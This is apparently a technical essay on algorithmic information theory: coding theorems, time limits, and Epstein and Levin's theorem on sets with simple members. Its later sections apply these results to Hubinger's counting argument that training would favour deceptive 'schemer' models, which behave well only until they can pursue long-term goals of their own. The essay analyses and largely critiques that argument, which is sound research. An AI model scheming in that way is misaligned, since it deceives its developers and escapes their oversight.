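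Soares is motivated by the arbitrary choices that programs contain. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, such as the centre of the room or a corner. Writing down the choice makes the program longer, but every other choice would have given a similar program for the same scene, so Soares thinks the choice should not count as complexity. He sees the same pattern in physics, where many descriptions that differ only in convention predict the same observations. The laws of physics would then have low alt-complexity but a relatively high K.

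He also points out that prediction with a universal prior depends on the total weight of the programs that make each prediction. Suppose the data have ruled out all programs except one 4-bit program, which predicts that the next bit will be 0, and three 5-bit programs, which predict 1. The 4-bit program has a weight of 1/16 and the 5-bit programs have a total weight of 3/32, so the prediction favours 1 by three to two, even though the shortest program predicts 0.

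Readers replied that the coding theorem limits the difference between the two measures to a constant. Soares accepted this in an addition to the post and withdrew much of his conjecture that alt-complexity would tidy up the whole field. But he maintained that the difference could matter. If the constant were 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could have up to 1,024 times the weight of the best short program. For our universe, the cluster might have, say, 512 times the weight. Soares thinks physics looks like this, and counts it as evidence for his measure.

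Soares is right that a constant can hide a large factor, and 10 bits is very generous compared with the figures from LISP and the lambda calculus. But his evidence from physics is weak, because having many equivalent descriptions does not show that the shortest one is long. Suppose a program of n bits needs k more bits to fix a convention, and all 2^k settings work. Together the 2^k programs have the same weight as one program of n bits. But one of the settings is all zeros, and when k is large, an instruction to write k zeros takes far fewer than k bits. The shortest program can use that setting and save almost all of the k bits. In physics, changing the convention may also change the rest of the description, so the all-zeros setting need not give the shortest program overall. Even then, the program from the coding theorem can run all the versions and wait for their common output to reach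 its threshold, without specifying a convention. To show that physics has a large gap, Soares would need to estimate both measures in a particular language, and he estimates neither.

The reply to Soares also covers only finite outputs, while a universe might produce an endless sequence of observations. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts that Gács refuted Levin's conjecture that the gap is also at most a constant for machines that print such sequences.

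Soares's preference for the total is reasonable for prediction, because predictions are calculated from the total. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* follows his suggestion and works with the probabilities directly, which makes some proofs simpler. But for finite outputs, having many programs can make an output at most c bits simpler than its shortest program alone does.

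## What changes with time limits and with behaviour on unlimited inputs

The coding theorem covers programs that have no time limit and print one finite string. A trained model must answer with limited computation, and it may receive inputs that nobody listed in advance.

### Programs that must be fast

The decoder in the proof runs all programs in parallel. If x has 2^900 programs of 1,100 bits, the decoder assigns x the 201-bit codeword only after all of them have halted. No computer could run that many programs, since 2^900 has 271 digits. The proof shows that the codeword exists but gives no practical way to recover x from it.

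*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) gives a different proof for the outputs of a known sampler, a program that uses coin tosses to choose what it prints. The proof identifies an output x by its position on a list of all n-bit strings, ordered from most to least probable. But making the list requires the probabilities of all 2^n strings, so this proof also involves an exhaustive search.

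With a time limit, the question becomes whether an output that a fast sampler prints with probability δ also has a fast program of about log2(1/δ) bits. "Fast" means taking at most some fixed power of the output's length in steps. A universal machine that reads coin tosses as its program and stops after t steps is itself a sampler. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) calls the distribution of its outputs the time-bounded universal distribution. If the answer is yes for this sampler, an output with many fast programs has a short fast one.

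The answer depends on how the program may use randomness. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) surveys several versions of K. Lu, Oliveira and Marius Zimand proved the table's results for rKt and pK^t. The lengths in the table omit smaller terms, which are mostly logarithmic.

| Measure | Programs it covers | Length for an output with probability δ | Status |
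|---|---|---|---|
| K | All programs, without a time limit | log2(1/δ) | Proved |
| K^t | Programs that print x within t steps | log2(1/δ) | Depends on an unproved assumption |
| rK^t | Programs that toss coins and print x within t steps with probability at least 2/3 | log2(1/δ) would be optimal | Open in general |
| rKt | The same without a fixed limit, but the measure adds log2 of the running time to the length | 2 log2(1/δ) | Proved |
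| pK^t | Programs that can read a public random string. For at least 2/3 of these strings, some program of the stated length prints x within t steps | log2(1/δ) | Proved |

The result for rKt does not guarantee a fast program. For δ = 2^(-200), it gives a total of about 400, which could mean a 200-bit program that runs for 2^200 steps.

The programs for pK^t are fast. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) outlines the method. The sampler reads a tape of random bits, and a fraction δ of all tapes make it print x. A sender and a receiver share a public random string and use it to draw 2/δ tapes. The probability that none of these tapes produces x is at most about 14%. If at least one does, the sender transmits its number, which takes log2(1/δ) + 1 bits, and the receiver runs the sampler once on that tape. For δ = 2^(-200), the sender transmits 201 bits and the receiver still runs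 the sampler only once.

A list of 2^201 tapes would be far too long for any public string. The actual proof therefore uses the string to choose a function that computes each tape directly from its number. The error is then no longer a constant, because it includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the sampler's running time.

The short program for x also changes with the public string. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, note that pK^t with a polynomial time limit is essentially -log2 of the time-bounded universal probability. They find it useful but "somewhat artificial" as a measure of compression. This leaves a gap in a counting argument, because an x with many fast programs has a short fast description relative to most public strings but may not have one short fast program that works without a public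 string.

### One program for every run

The measure rK^t does require a single program, though the program may toss coins as it runs. Hirahara and colleagues prove a coding theorem for rK^t when a fast algorithm can read the beginning of a sampler's output and accurately estimate the probability that the next bit is 0.

Their method builds on arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the line from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1, and keeps the part for the actual bit. It repeats this on the remaining part for each bit of x. The final part is as long as the probability of x, so about log2(1/δ) bits are enough to locate it. The decoder makes the same divisions to recover the bits of x.

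A prediction algorithm that tosses coins can give the encoder and the decoder slightly different estimates. They would then divide the line at different points, and the decoder could print the wrong string. The method therefore adds a small random shift to each estimate and rounds the result to a coarse grid. With a suitable shift, both nearly always get the same number. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, the code only needs to include the shift as extra information, which takes a logarithmic number of bits. Very improbable bits need separate treatment, so the bound for the worst outputs is (1 + ε) log2(1/δ) plus a logarithmic term, for any constant ε > 0. For most outputs, the factor 1 + ε disappears.

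Hirahara and colleagues also connect rK^t with cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography requires such functions. They consider samplers that print two strings, x and y, and ask whether x has a short fast program that can read y. Its length should be about log2(1/δ), where δ is now the probability of x given y. They prove that this conditional coding theorem holds for typical outputs of every fast sampler if and only if one-way functions do not exist. (In the precise statement, "holds" means for infinitely many lengths.)

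A simple case shows one direction. Let f be a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs, and let a sampler choose x at random and print it with y = f(x). Given y, only one x is possible, so its conditional probability is 1 and log2(1/δ) is 0. If the conditional theorem held, there would be a fast program of only logarithmic length that computes x from y. There are few enough programs of that length to run them all and check each result by applying f. This would invert f quickly, contradicting the assumption that f is one-way.

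Most cryptographers expect one-way functions to exist, so the conditional theorem is probably false. But counting programs for a single output requires only the unconditional theorem, which could be true whether or not one-way functions exist. If they do not exist, the unconditional theorem holds for typical outputs. The unproved assumption behind the result for K^t would also imply the unconditional theorem.

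Even when a short program exists, it may be hard to find. Zimand proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some fast sampler has outputs that no fast algorithm can compress almost optimally on average. His example sampler prints n random bits half the time. Otherwise it stretches a random seed of at most n^(1/3) bits (100 bits if n is a million) into n bits, using a pseudorandom generator whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from random strings. A fast, near-optimal compressor would distinguish them, because it would make the generator's outputs far shorter and leave the random strings almost unchanged. So even a proof that short programs exist would not be a reason to expect training to find them.

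### The unproved assumptions after autumn 2026

The result for K^t comes from Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow. Their assumption concerns circuits, which compute by combining simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT. It requires a problem with two properties:

- An algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows at most exponentially with the input length n.
- Circuits that solve it must have exponentially many gates, even if they also contain special gates that solve certain very hard problems in one step.

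Such a problem would let a program contain short seeds in place of long random strings. In 2022 Lu and Oliveira judged a proof to be far beyond known techniques, and warned that strong assumptions of this kind could be false.

Several old questions about computation have since been answered. For example, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm also yields a new lower bound on circuit size. Some problem in the class E^NP, which includes every problem solvable in exponential time, needs circuits whose size grows at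 least like n times the square root of log n.

In November 2026 it was still open whether any problem in the class needs circuits of size n log n. Antunes and Fortnow's assumption implies that one does, so it is also unproved. The assumption is much stronger, because it requires an exponential bound. For n = 1,000, leaving out constants, the proved bound is about 3,200 gates and the open one about 10,000, while an exponential bound of only 2^(n/10) would be 2^100 gates.

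The 3-SAT algorithm also weakens the case that the factor of two for rKt is the best possible. Lu and Oliveira report that no fast encoder can achieve a smaller factor if there are pseudorandom generators that nobody can break much faster than by trying every seed. They compared this condition to the strong exponential time hypothesis, a similar claim about satisfiability problems. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, so the new algorithm refutes both. The comparison is therefore no longer a reason to believe that such generators exist, although the algorithm does not directly break them, because a formula that describes a generator can have far more variables than its seed has bits.

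In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still knew of no optimal theorem for rK^t that covers all fast samplers. Inferring a short fast program from many fast ones therefore requires allowing public random strings, restricting the sampler, or relying on an unproved assumption.

### Behaviour on a finite set of inputs

If we drop the time limit, the coding theorem applies directly to a function on finitely many inputs, because its answers form a finite table.

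We fix the set of inputs and fill a tape with coin tosses. We then run the machine on each input, using the same tape every time, and print the table of answers once it has answered all of them. This procedure is a machine that reads random bits and prints a finite string. If it prints a certain table with probability 2^(-200), then that table has a program of 200 bits, up to a constant. A program can compute the function by generating the table and looking up the answer.

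The program must also be able to determine the set of inputs. If we don't give it the set separately, we have to add the length of a description of the set. The description is often short, even when the table is large. For example, "all pairs of whole numbers below 10,000" describes 100 million addition problems.

We count two programs as equivalent if they agree on the chosen inputs, even if they differ on others. On the training inputs alone, a schemer and a model that is not scheming can have the same table. To count them separately, we have to include inputs on which they behave differently. The larger set can still be finite. For example, the set of all texts of up to a million characters is finite and can be described in a few words.

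### Programs that never finish listing

A program for an infinite set can list the members one at a time, but it never finishes. The proof of the coding theorem then fails because no finite part of their lists is enough to show that two programs list the same set.

Suppose many programs have listed 2 and 4 so far, and the decoder has assigned a codeword that also lists 2 and 4. Half of the programs then add 6 but never 7, while the other half add 7 but never 6. The codeword can match only one group, because a number cannot be removed once it is listed. The other group needs a new codeword, and many such splits can use up the available codewords.

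Robert Solovay proved a weaker bound in 1977. If a random tape makes the machine list a given set with probability 2^(-h), then some program of about 3h bits lists that set, with an error that grows with the logarithm of h. In 2007, Nikolay Vereshchagin reduced the factor from three to two for finite sets. His result concerns programs that never indicate that the list is complete. If the program halts after the last member, the ordinary coding theorem applies. As of 2007, nobody knew whether the factor of three could be lowered for infinite sets.

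Solovay's bound also covers functions on all whole numbers. A program that computes such a function can list every input with its answer. Conversely, a program that lists these pairs can compute the function by running until the pair for the given input appears.

A factor of three leaves much more room than a constant for sets whose long programs outweigh their shortest one. Suppose an infinite set has a shortest program of 1,000 bits and another 2^900 programs of 1,100 bits. The long programs have a total probability of 2^(-200), so Solovay's bound gives a program of about 600 bits, which rules out this example if we ignore the smaller terms. If there are only 2^700 long programs, their total probability is 2^(-400) and the bound is about 1,200 bits. This allows a shortest program of 1,000 bits, even though the long programs outweigh it by a factor of 2^600. The bound would still allow the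 example if we multiplied the program lengths and the exponent 700 by a thousand, but it does not show that such a set exists.

### Sequences produced bit by bit

The situation is much better for the beginning of a sequence. Here we compare the probability that a machine's output begins with x to the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, which is called the monotone complexity of x. Shen and colleagues credit Claus-Peter Schnorr and Levin with introducing it in the 1970s, when they linked complexity to randomness.

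In 1983, Gács refuted Levin's conjecture by showing that no constant bounds the gap between this length and -log2 of the probability. For infinitely many strings, the gap is at least a certain function of their length that grows without limit, but extremely slowly. In 2011, Adam Day raised this lower bound to roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of the length.

The gap cannot be very large either. For each string x of n bits, we multiply the probability that the output begins with x by m(n), the universal probability of the number n. No output can begin with two different strings of the same length, so the products for all strings of all lengths add up to at most 1. We can also approximate each product from below by running programs. The proof of the coding theorem needs only these two properties, so x has a program whose length is at most -log2 of the probability plus K(n), up to a constant.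 For a sequence of a million bits, K(n) is at most about forty bits. Day's lower bound on the gap is about four bits at that length, ignoring constants.

If we put the inputs in a fixed order, a function with yes-or-no answers becomes a sequence of bits. Its first n answers therefore have a program at most about K(n) bits longer than −log₂ of their probability. Solovay's larger factor matters only when the same program must also be correct on every later input.

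### How long a program has to be to fit the training data

Training data determine only some of a model's answers. In *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, Epstein (2019) proves that for N examples with yes-or-no labels, some program of about N bits agrees with all of them and also labels every other input, unless the examples carry a lot of information about which programs halt. The shortest such program has length at most N plus the amount of that information, up to a logarithmic error.

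Storing N labels takes N bits, but the program must also match each label to its input, and the theorem leaves almost no room for storing the inputs. Suppose the sample is 1,000 labelled pictures of a million bits each. A table containing the pictures would take a billion bits, whereas the theorem gives a program of about 1,000 bits, plus the smaller terms.

We can write a labelling as a string in which bit i is the label of input i. In Epstein's example, the sample gives inputs 2 and 4 the label 0. Four of the sixteen four-bit strings agree with it: 0000, 0010, 1000 and 1010. Each label fixes one bit, so a fraction 2^(-N) of all strings agree with N labels.

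If we draw a list of somewhat more than 2^N random strings, one of them will probably agree with the sample, and its position on the list takes about N bits to specify. A short program cannot contain all these random strings, so it needs a list that it can compute. Epstein uses a general theorem about sets of strings to show that a short enough program exists for any sample that contains little information about halting. The program generates a suitable string, reads the labels from it, and answers 0 for any input beyond the string's end. For the pictures, the string could have 2^1,000,000 bits, so the program would be useless in practice.

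The exception for information about halting is necessary. Suppose we pick a large number L and record, for every input, whether each program of at most L bits answers 0, answers 1 or does neither. There are only finitely many possible records, so two inputs a and b must have the same one. If we label a with 0 and b with 1, no program of at most L bits gives both labels correctly, although the sample has only two examples.

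To find a and b this way, we have to know which programs halt. No algorithm can find such a pair from L alone when L is large. If one could, a short program could repeat the search, answer 0 for a and 1 for everything else, and so fit the sample with far fewer than L bits. Ordinary training data should not contain much information about which programs halt.

The theorem limits how complex a rule can be and still compete with memorising the labels. With 1,000 labels, a program of about 1,000 bits can memorise them, so it outweighs any single 5,000-bit program by a factor of about 2^4,000. With a trillion labels, memorising outweighs only rules that take more than about a trillion bits.

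## Whether a large class of complex programs can outweigh one simple program

The coding theorem covers the many programs for a single output. A counting argument compares classes of outputs, and a class can be probable even if each of its members is very improbable. Suppose a class has 2^200 members, each with a shortest program of 1,200 bits, and its rival is a single output whose shortest program is 1,100 bits. Ignoring constant factors, the rival is 2^100 times as probable as any one member. But the members together have probability 2^200 times 2^(-1200), or 2^(-1000), so the class is 2^100 times as probable as the rival.

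In *Sets Have Simple Members*, Epstein and Levin (2011) raise the same doubt about Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. The simplest hypothesis has a higher universal probability than any other single one, but the complicated hypotheses that fit might together be far more probable. They prove that this happens only for sets that no realistic process would produce.

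### The theorem

Let D be a finite set of strings, and let its weight m(D) be the sum of m(x) over its members. Then D has a member x with

K(x) ≤ -log2 m(D) + I(D:H),

up to a logarithmic error. I(D:H) is the amount of information that D contains about which programs halt. For an ordinary set it is close to zero, so the simplest member has about -log2 m(D) bits. It cannot have many fewer, because the weight of the set includes the weight of its simplest member.

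An ordinary set with a weight of 2^(-1000) must therefore contain a member of about 1,000 bits. The class in the example has that weight but no such member, so it must contain roughly 200 bits of information about which programs halt.

Appending every possible 200-bit string to a random 1,000-bit string gives an ordinary set of the same size. Most of its 2^200 members need programs of about 1,200 bits, but the random string followed by 200 zeros needs only about 1,000. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (Epstein, 2021) gives sets of this kind as examples that are usually not exotic. The string with the zeros has about the same weight as all the 1,200-bit members together. It outweighs the 1,100-bit rival by itself, so comparing total weights gives the same result as comparing shortest programs.

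The theorem implies that the class as a whole is not much more probable than its simplest member. The simplest member still need not be the most likely outcome by a wide margin. If we run random programs until one prints a member of this set, we may well get a 1,200-bit string.

The theorem is easy to prove when a short program can list D. Such a program can run all other programs in parallel and print the first output that belongs to D, so describing some member of D takes only a few more bits than describing D. The proof is harder when D has a long description, as does the set of all hypotheses that fit a million bits of data.

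### Information about which programs halt

The halting sequence H has a 1 in place i if program number i halts and a 0 if it runs forever. I(D:H) is K(D) minus the length of the shortest program that prints D when it can look up any bit of H.

Epstein gives the example of the set of all n-bit strings that have no program much shorter than themselves. For n = 1,000, a description of the set needs at least about 1,000 bits, because a program that prints the whole set can easily be changed to print only its first member. But a program that can look up H can be short, because it needs to contain little besides the value of n. It runs the shorter programs that halt, removes their outputs from the list of all n-bit strings, and prints the rest. The set therefore contains about 1,000 bits of information about H.

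We could make the same list without H if we knew how many programs shorter than 1,000 bits halt, a number with up to 1,000 binary digits. We would run them all in parallel until that many had halted, and we would then know that the rest never halt.

This set is an extreme case of a class that outweighs its simplest member. A program of about twenty bits, plus a constant, can copy the next 1,000 bits from the tape, and most 1,000-bit strings belong to the set. The set's weight is therefore about 2^(-20), while its simplest member needs a program of 1,000 bits.

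Epstein and Levin call sets with a lot of information about halting exotic, because there is no way to generate one. An algorithm can add at most the length of its own program to the amount of this information in its input. Coin tosses provide k bits of it with a probability of only about 2^(-k). Levin explains in *Forbidden Information* that combining computation with chance does not help. A process that starts without such information would produce the 200 bits in the example with a probability of about 2^(-200).

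Levin also proposes that no physical process can do better, and calls this the Independence Postulate. For instance, the sequence of all mathematical publications should contain little information about the sequence of all true statements of arithmetic. He describes the postulate as "an unprovable postulate, supported by proven arguments" and compares it to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. He argues that we explain complicated processes by simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and that neither kind adds information about a mathematical target. If a class comes from a computer that processes data and random numbers, the proven results cover the processing. We need the postulate only to assume that the data were ordinary to begin with.

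However, an exotic set can be easy to define. "All 1,000-bit strings without a shorter program" is a short description in English, but no short program lists those strings. A class defined by a property is therefore not necessarily ordinary. It is ordinary if a short algorithm, using only ordinary data, can test a finite list of candidates for the property, because the algorithm can then list the class. But there may be no such algorithm if the property concerns what a program would do on unlimited inputs or with unlimited time.

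### Sets with only complex members

Epstein and Levin describe two ways to make a set without simple members. One is to choose a few strings at random. Sixteen random 1,000-bit strings will probably all need programs of nearly 1,000 bits. But the set has only sixteen times the weight of a typical member, and its description contains almost all the information in each member.

Adding more strings to a set increases its total weight but also brings in simpler strings. Among 2^200 random strings of 1,000 bits, one will probably begin with about 200 zeros, so describing it takes only about 800 bits. The whole set has a weight of about 2^(-800), which is about the weight of that one string. The talk *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein, 2014) states the general rule that every ordinary sample of 2^n items contains an outlier whose description is about n bits shorter than expected from its probability.

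The other way is to use the halting sequence to select the complex strings, as in the set of all 1,000-bit strings that no shorter program outputs. This set contains little information about most of its members but a lot about H.

The two methods can also be combined. We take a random string of 1,000 bits, add every possible 200-bit ending, and keep only the results that have no program shorter than themselves. This removes the string that ends in 200 zeros and every other simple member. Close to 2^200 strings of about 1,200 bits remain, as in the example at the start, but we need about 200 bits of information about halting to know which strings to remove.

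The table compares these sets, leaving out terms of about twenty bits.

| Set | Weight | Bits of information about halting | Bits needed for the simplest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random strings of 1,000 bits | 2^(-996) | About 0 | About 996 |
| 2^200 random strings of 1,000 bits | 2^(-800) | About 0 | About 800 |
| All 1,000-bit strings without a shorter program | About 1 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
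| A random 1,000-bit string with every 200-bit ending | 2^(-1000) | About 0 | About 1,000 |
| The same set without its simple members | 2^(-1000) | About 200 | About 1,200 |

In each row, the simplest member has a complexity of about -log2 of the set's weight plus the number of bits of information the set has about halting. By the theorem, no set can have a simplest member more complex than that.

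### How the proof works

Like Epstein's proof about labelled examples, this proof replaces a long random list with one that a short program can compute. Suppose D has a weight of 2^(-1000). If we draw 2^1005 outputs at random according to their universal probabilities, the probability that none of them is in D is about e^(-32), or one in 80 trillion. Specifying the position of a member of D on such a list takes 1,005 bits.

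Epstein (2022), in *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints*, starts with the simpler case in which an algorithm can compute the weights. Random lists miss few heavy sets on average, so at least one particular list also misses few, and a program can search for it. But the program can only watch the universal probabilities grow, and a set that seemed light may turn out to be heavy after the list is complete. Epstein and Levin therefore build the list gradually:

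1. Find a simple probability distribution Q over finite sets for which D is typical. This means that we cannot describe D in many fewer bits than its probability under Q suggests.
2. Rearrange the universal machine so that programs that halt sooner lie further to the left on the line from 0 to 1. Divide the line into 2^1005 equal intervals. All tapes in an interval begin with the same 1,005 bits.
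3. Give every set a score of 1. Then go from left to right through the intervals in which every tape halts, and choose one output from each for the list.
4. If the chosen output belongs to a set, reduce that set's score to 0 permanently. Otherwise multiply its score by e^a, where a is the share of tapes in the interval that print a member of the set.
5. Always choose an output that does not raise the average score, weighted by Q.

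To see that step 5 is always possible, suppose we chose the output by picking a random tape from the interval. A set with share a would avoid the chosen output with probability 1 - a, and its score would then grow by a factor of e^a. On average, its score would change by a factor of (1 - a)e^a, which is never more than 1 (for a = 1/2, it is about 0.82). Since a random choice does not raise the score on average, at least one output must not raise it. Epstein and Levin call this the key point of the proof.

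The weight of D is 2^(-1000), so its shares in the 2^1005 intervals add up to 32. At most 1 of this can come from the single interval where some tapes halt and others don't, which leaves at least 31. If the list missed D, the score of D would therefore be at least e^31. The average score is at most 1, so sets that score this high have a total probability of at most e^(-31) under Q, or about one in 29 trillion. A short program can identify these sets, and a typical set does not belong to such an improbable group, so the list must contain a member of D. Describing that member requires Q, the number of intervals, and the 1,005 bits that identify the right interval.

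If D is less typical, we use more intervals. Doubling their number adds one bit to the description and roughly squares the small probability. Levin (2014) streamlines this proof in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* and credits its central idea to Epstein.

To find Q, we take the shortest program for D on the rearranged machine and cut it at the first point after which every long enough continuation halts. Q gives the probability of each output when we continue the first part at random. A program that can look up H can find the first part from its length alone, so the first part has at most about as many bits as D has information about halting. Q is therefore simple for an ordinary set.

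The argument depends on allowing Q to be any probability distribution. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (Vovk, 2026) proves a version of Epstein and Levin's result for the outputs of random programs. The probability that such an output is untypical for every distribution with a description of at most α bits is about 2^(-α). If we allow only distributions that make all members of a finite set equally likely, the probability falls more slowly than 1/log log α, and untypical objects are common. With the broader definition, the probability that a random program prints a set that outweighs its simplest member by a factor of more than 2^g is at most about 2^(-g), apart from the logarithmic terms.

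*Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) proves the theorem with a game. Alice gradually assigns weights to strings, and Bob marks a small number of strings. He must mark a member of almost every set that becomes heavy. Whenever Alice adds weight to a string, Bob can mark that string with probability proportional to the added weight. This random strategy has a positive chance of beating anything Alice does, so she has no strategy that always wins. The game can be made finite, and in a finite game of this kind one player must have a winning strategy. Since Alice doesn't have one, Bob does.

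### The error, infinite sets and time limits

The error term is larger than in the coding theorem. Muchnik and colleagues prove that if D has a weight of more than 2^(-k) and is typical for a distribution with an α-bit description, it has a member of at most k + K(k) + log2 K(k) + α bits, plus a constant and a term that depends on how typical D is. For k = 1,000, K(k) + log2 K(k) is at most about 25 bits, apart from the machine's constant. An ordinary class could therefore outweigh its simplest member by a factor of 2^25, or about 30 million, without contradicting the theorem. For k = 1,000,000, these terms rise to about 45 bits. The theorem is useful for comparing classes that differ by hundreds of bits, but not by only twenty.

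The theorem is about finite sets of finite strings, such as tables of answers to a fixed list of questions. Epstein extends it to some infinite sets. Suppose we have a message y and want a string that approximates it to within a certain error. There may be infinitely many such strings, but an algorithm can list them. Epstein stops the list when the strings found so far have about half the total weight, and applies the theorem to those. The simplest approximation then needs at most about -log2 of the total weight in bits, plus the information that y contains about which programs halt.

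Like the coding theorem, this theorem puts no limit on how long programs run. Epstein and Levin note that versions with limited memory are usually straightforward, but versions with limited time often are not, because one-way functions are hard to invert.

*Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* proves a version with a time limit, using the same unproved assumption about circuits as Antunes and Fortnow. If a set has a fast membership test, and a fast sampler prints a member of the set with probability δ, then some member has a fast program of log2(1/δ) bits, up to a logarithmic error.

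One application starts with a square table of zeros and ones. We want to give each column a plus or minus sign so that no row has a large total. With 10,000 rows and columns, random signs keep every total between about -1,200 and 1,200 with probability above 1/2. Under the assumption, a fast program whose length grows only with the logarithm of the table's size can print suitable signs. This requires a fast algorithm that generates the table from its size alone, so the result does not cover a class that depends on a large body of data from the outside world.

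## The argument for scheming when it counts programs

Hubinger has argued for scheming both by counting models and by comparing how simple they are. The coding theorem and Epstein and Levin's theorem on whole classes determine how independent these two arguments can be.

### Counting as a first pass at simplicity

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger assumes that training is so thorough that a model can score perfectly only if it fully understands what its developers want. He describes three kinds of model that could do this, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has exactly the same values as God, Martin Luther because he cares about doing whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears punishment. Models like Pascal are the schemers, and they can care about anything,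 as long as they care about it over the long term and have a reason to behave well for now.

Hubinger then asks which kind training would produce if it always settled on a simple model that fits the data. As a first pass, he measures simplicity by counting the models of each kind. There is essentially one Christ, since there is only one way to copy God's values exactly. There are more Luthers, because they can point to different copies of the Bible or understand it in equivalent ways. There are far more Pascals, so it probably takes fewer bits to pick out a Pascal from all possible models.

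He then gives a more concrete version, in which a model consists of a world model, a search procedure and an objective. All three kinds must understand the world and plan well, so he assumes they differ only in the objective. A Christ has to contain a full description of what the developers want. A Luther needs a pointer that always leads to what they want. A Pascal needs only the simplest long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. If the developers want something more complicated, the objectives of the Christ and the Luther get longer, but the Pascal's stays the same.

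This version compares only the simplest member of each class, whereas a count covers the whole class. Hubinger notes this difference but says that the simplest member is a good approximation under a simplicity prior. He doesn't prove this in the talk. When many programs compute the same function, it follows from the coding theorem. But Pascals with different goals compute different functions, so his claim about them needs Epstein and Levin's theorem, which confirms the approximation for ordinary classes, with a logarithmic error.

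Both versions ignore running time. Hubinger concedes that schemers are slower, because they have to work out that behaving well serves their goal. He doubts that favouring fast models would help much, because he expects a strong preference for speed to make models generalise badly. His evidence is a graph of translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fit the training data perfectly do worst on new data. But the number of parameters doesn't isolate speed, because it also limits how long a description the model can contain. The graph could therefore almost as easily be evidence against preferring short descriptions.

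### The formal version

Hubinger gave a more formal argument in 2024, in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He wanted it to rely on counting, so he assumed for the sake of argument that the simplest aligned objective is simpler than the simplest deceptive one. The world model and the search procedure again take the same number of bits in every model. For the objective he uses three lengths:

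- The simplest aligned objective takes a bits.
- Every long-term objective needs at least l bits, which make it long-term but do not settle what it is about.
- The simplest deceptive objective takes l + b bits, where the extra b bits specify one particular long-term objective.

He assumes that l < a < l + b. If coin tosses fill the tape, the model is aligned when the part of the tape for the objective begins with the right a bits. It is deceptive when that part begins with the right l bits, whatever comes next. Deception is more probable because it requires fewer particular bits, even though any complete deceptive objective is longer than the aligned one.

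Hubinger gave no numbers. The numbers below, and the analysis based on them, do not come from the discussion. Let l be 1,000, b be 200 and a be 1,100. The aligned objective then has probability 2^(-1100). Each deceptive objective has probability 2^(-1200), but there are 2^200 of them, so their total is 2^(-1000). Deception is 2^100 times as probable as alignment. (The bits for the world model and the search reduce both probabilities by the same factor, so we can leave them out.)

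### A goal made of zeros

For the argument to work, the first 1,000 bits must make the machine read the next 200 bits and use them as the goal. Any 200 bits will do, including 200 zeros. We can therefore replace the instruction to read 200 bits from the tape with an instruction to use 200 zeros. If this takes 20 more bits, the new program has 1,020 bits and yields a deceptive objective as good as any other. It is 80 bits shorter than the program for the aligned objective, so it alone is 2^80 times as probable.

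So the simplest deceptive objective takes fewer than 1,200 bits and is simpler than the aligned one. The assumption that it takes 1,200 bits, which was meant to separate counting from simplicity, contradicts the assumption that any completion will work.

The figure of 20 bits is a guess, and on some machines the new instruction could be much longer. But its length grows only with the logarithm of b. If we multiply all three of Hubinger's lengths by a hundred, a exceeds l by 10,000 bits, but the instruction to write zeros grows by only about ten bits. In general, counting and simplicity can give different answers only if a exceeds l by less than the length of this instruction. When they do differ and the instruction takes 20 bits, the count favours deception by a factor of at most about a million, which is small enough that a change of universal machine could easily reverse it.

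Hubinger's argument does work for some languages that are not universal. Suppose a model stores its goal in a slot of exactly 200 bits, and the language has no way to abbreviate a row of zeros. Every deceptive objective then takes 1,200 bits. Together, these objectives are still 2^100 times as probable as the 1,100-bit aligned objective, so their number outweighs its greater simplicity. But Hubinger derives his probabilities from a universal machine, which can abbreviate. Defending the counting argument this way would require showing that trained networks store goals in something like a fixed slot.

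The count does affect which schemer we should expect. If all 2^200 completions work, the 1,020-bit program has only about a millionth of the class's total weight. Most of the weight belongs to schemers with arbitrary goals. Carlsmith points out that a stronger preference for simplicity leads to a different prediction. If training always selected the simplest model, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, we should expect a schemer that wants hydrogen even if all its training involved gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes.

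### When only some completions work

In most programming languages, 200 random bits are gibberish, and even a meaningful long-term goal may give a model no reason to scheme. For example, a model that wants above all never to deceive anyone would give up that goal if it used deception to pursue it.

If only one completion in 2^q yields a schemer that scores well in training, the total probability of the deceptive class falls from 2^(-l) to 2^(-l-q). The table continues the example with l = 1,000, b = 200 and a single aligned objective of 1,100 bits. It leaves out logarithmic terms and the machine's constant.

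| Share of completions that work | Number of deceptive objectives | Their total probability | Length of the simplest | More probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2^200 | 2^(-1000) | About 1,000 bits | Deceptive, by 2^100 |
| One in 2^50 | 2^150 | 2^(-1050) | About 1,050 bits | Deceptive, by 2^50 |
| One in 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^(-1100) | About 1,100 bits | Neither |
| One in 2^150 | 2^50 | 2^(-1150) | About 1,150 bits | Aligned, by 2^50 |
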